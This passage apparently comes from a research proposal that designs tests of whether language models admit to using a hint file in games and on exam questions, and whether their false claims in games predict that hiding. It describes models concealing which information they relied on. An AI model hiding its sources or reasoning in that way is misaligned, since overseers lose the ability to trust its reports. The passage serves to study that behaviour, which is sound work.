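- play the same game with a file that names one of two equally likely codes;
- answer exam questions with the same kind of file attached.

The first two tasks are both set in the game, but only one includes a hint. The last two give the same hint in different settings. If a model acknowledges the file about as often in the game as on the exam questions, then hint tests inside games are a useful guide to hint tests elsewhere. If its rate of false claims in the plain game also predicts how often it hides the file, games would be more informative than the present evidence suggests.

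With only 12 models, a correlation below about 0.58 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. Stronger models might do better on all three tasks because they make fewer mistakes, so the researchers should compare models of similar ability or adjust for accuracy. They should also repeat the comparison on agent tasks with detailed logs, since those are closer to the work people want to supervise.
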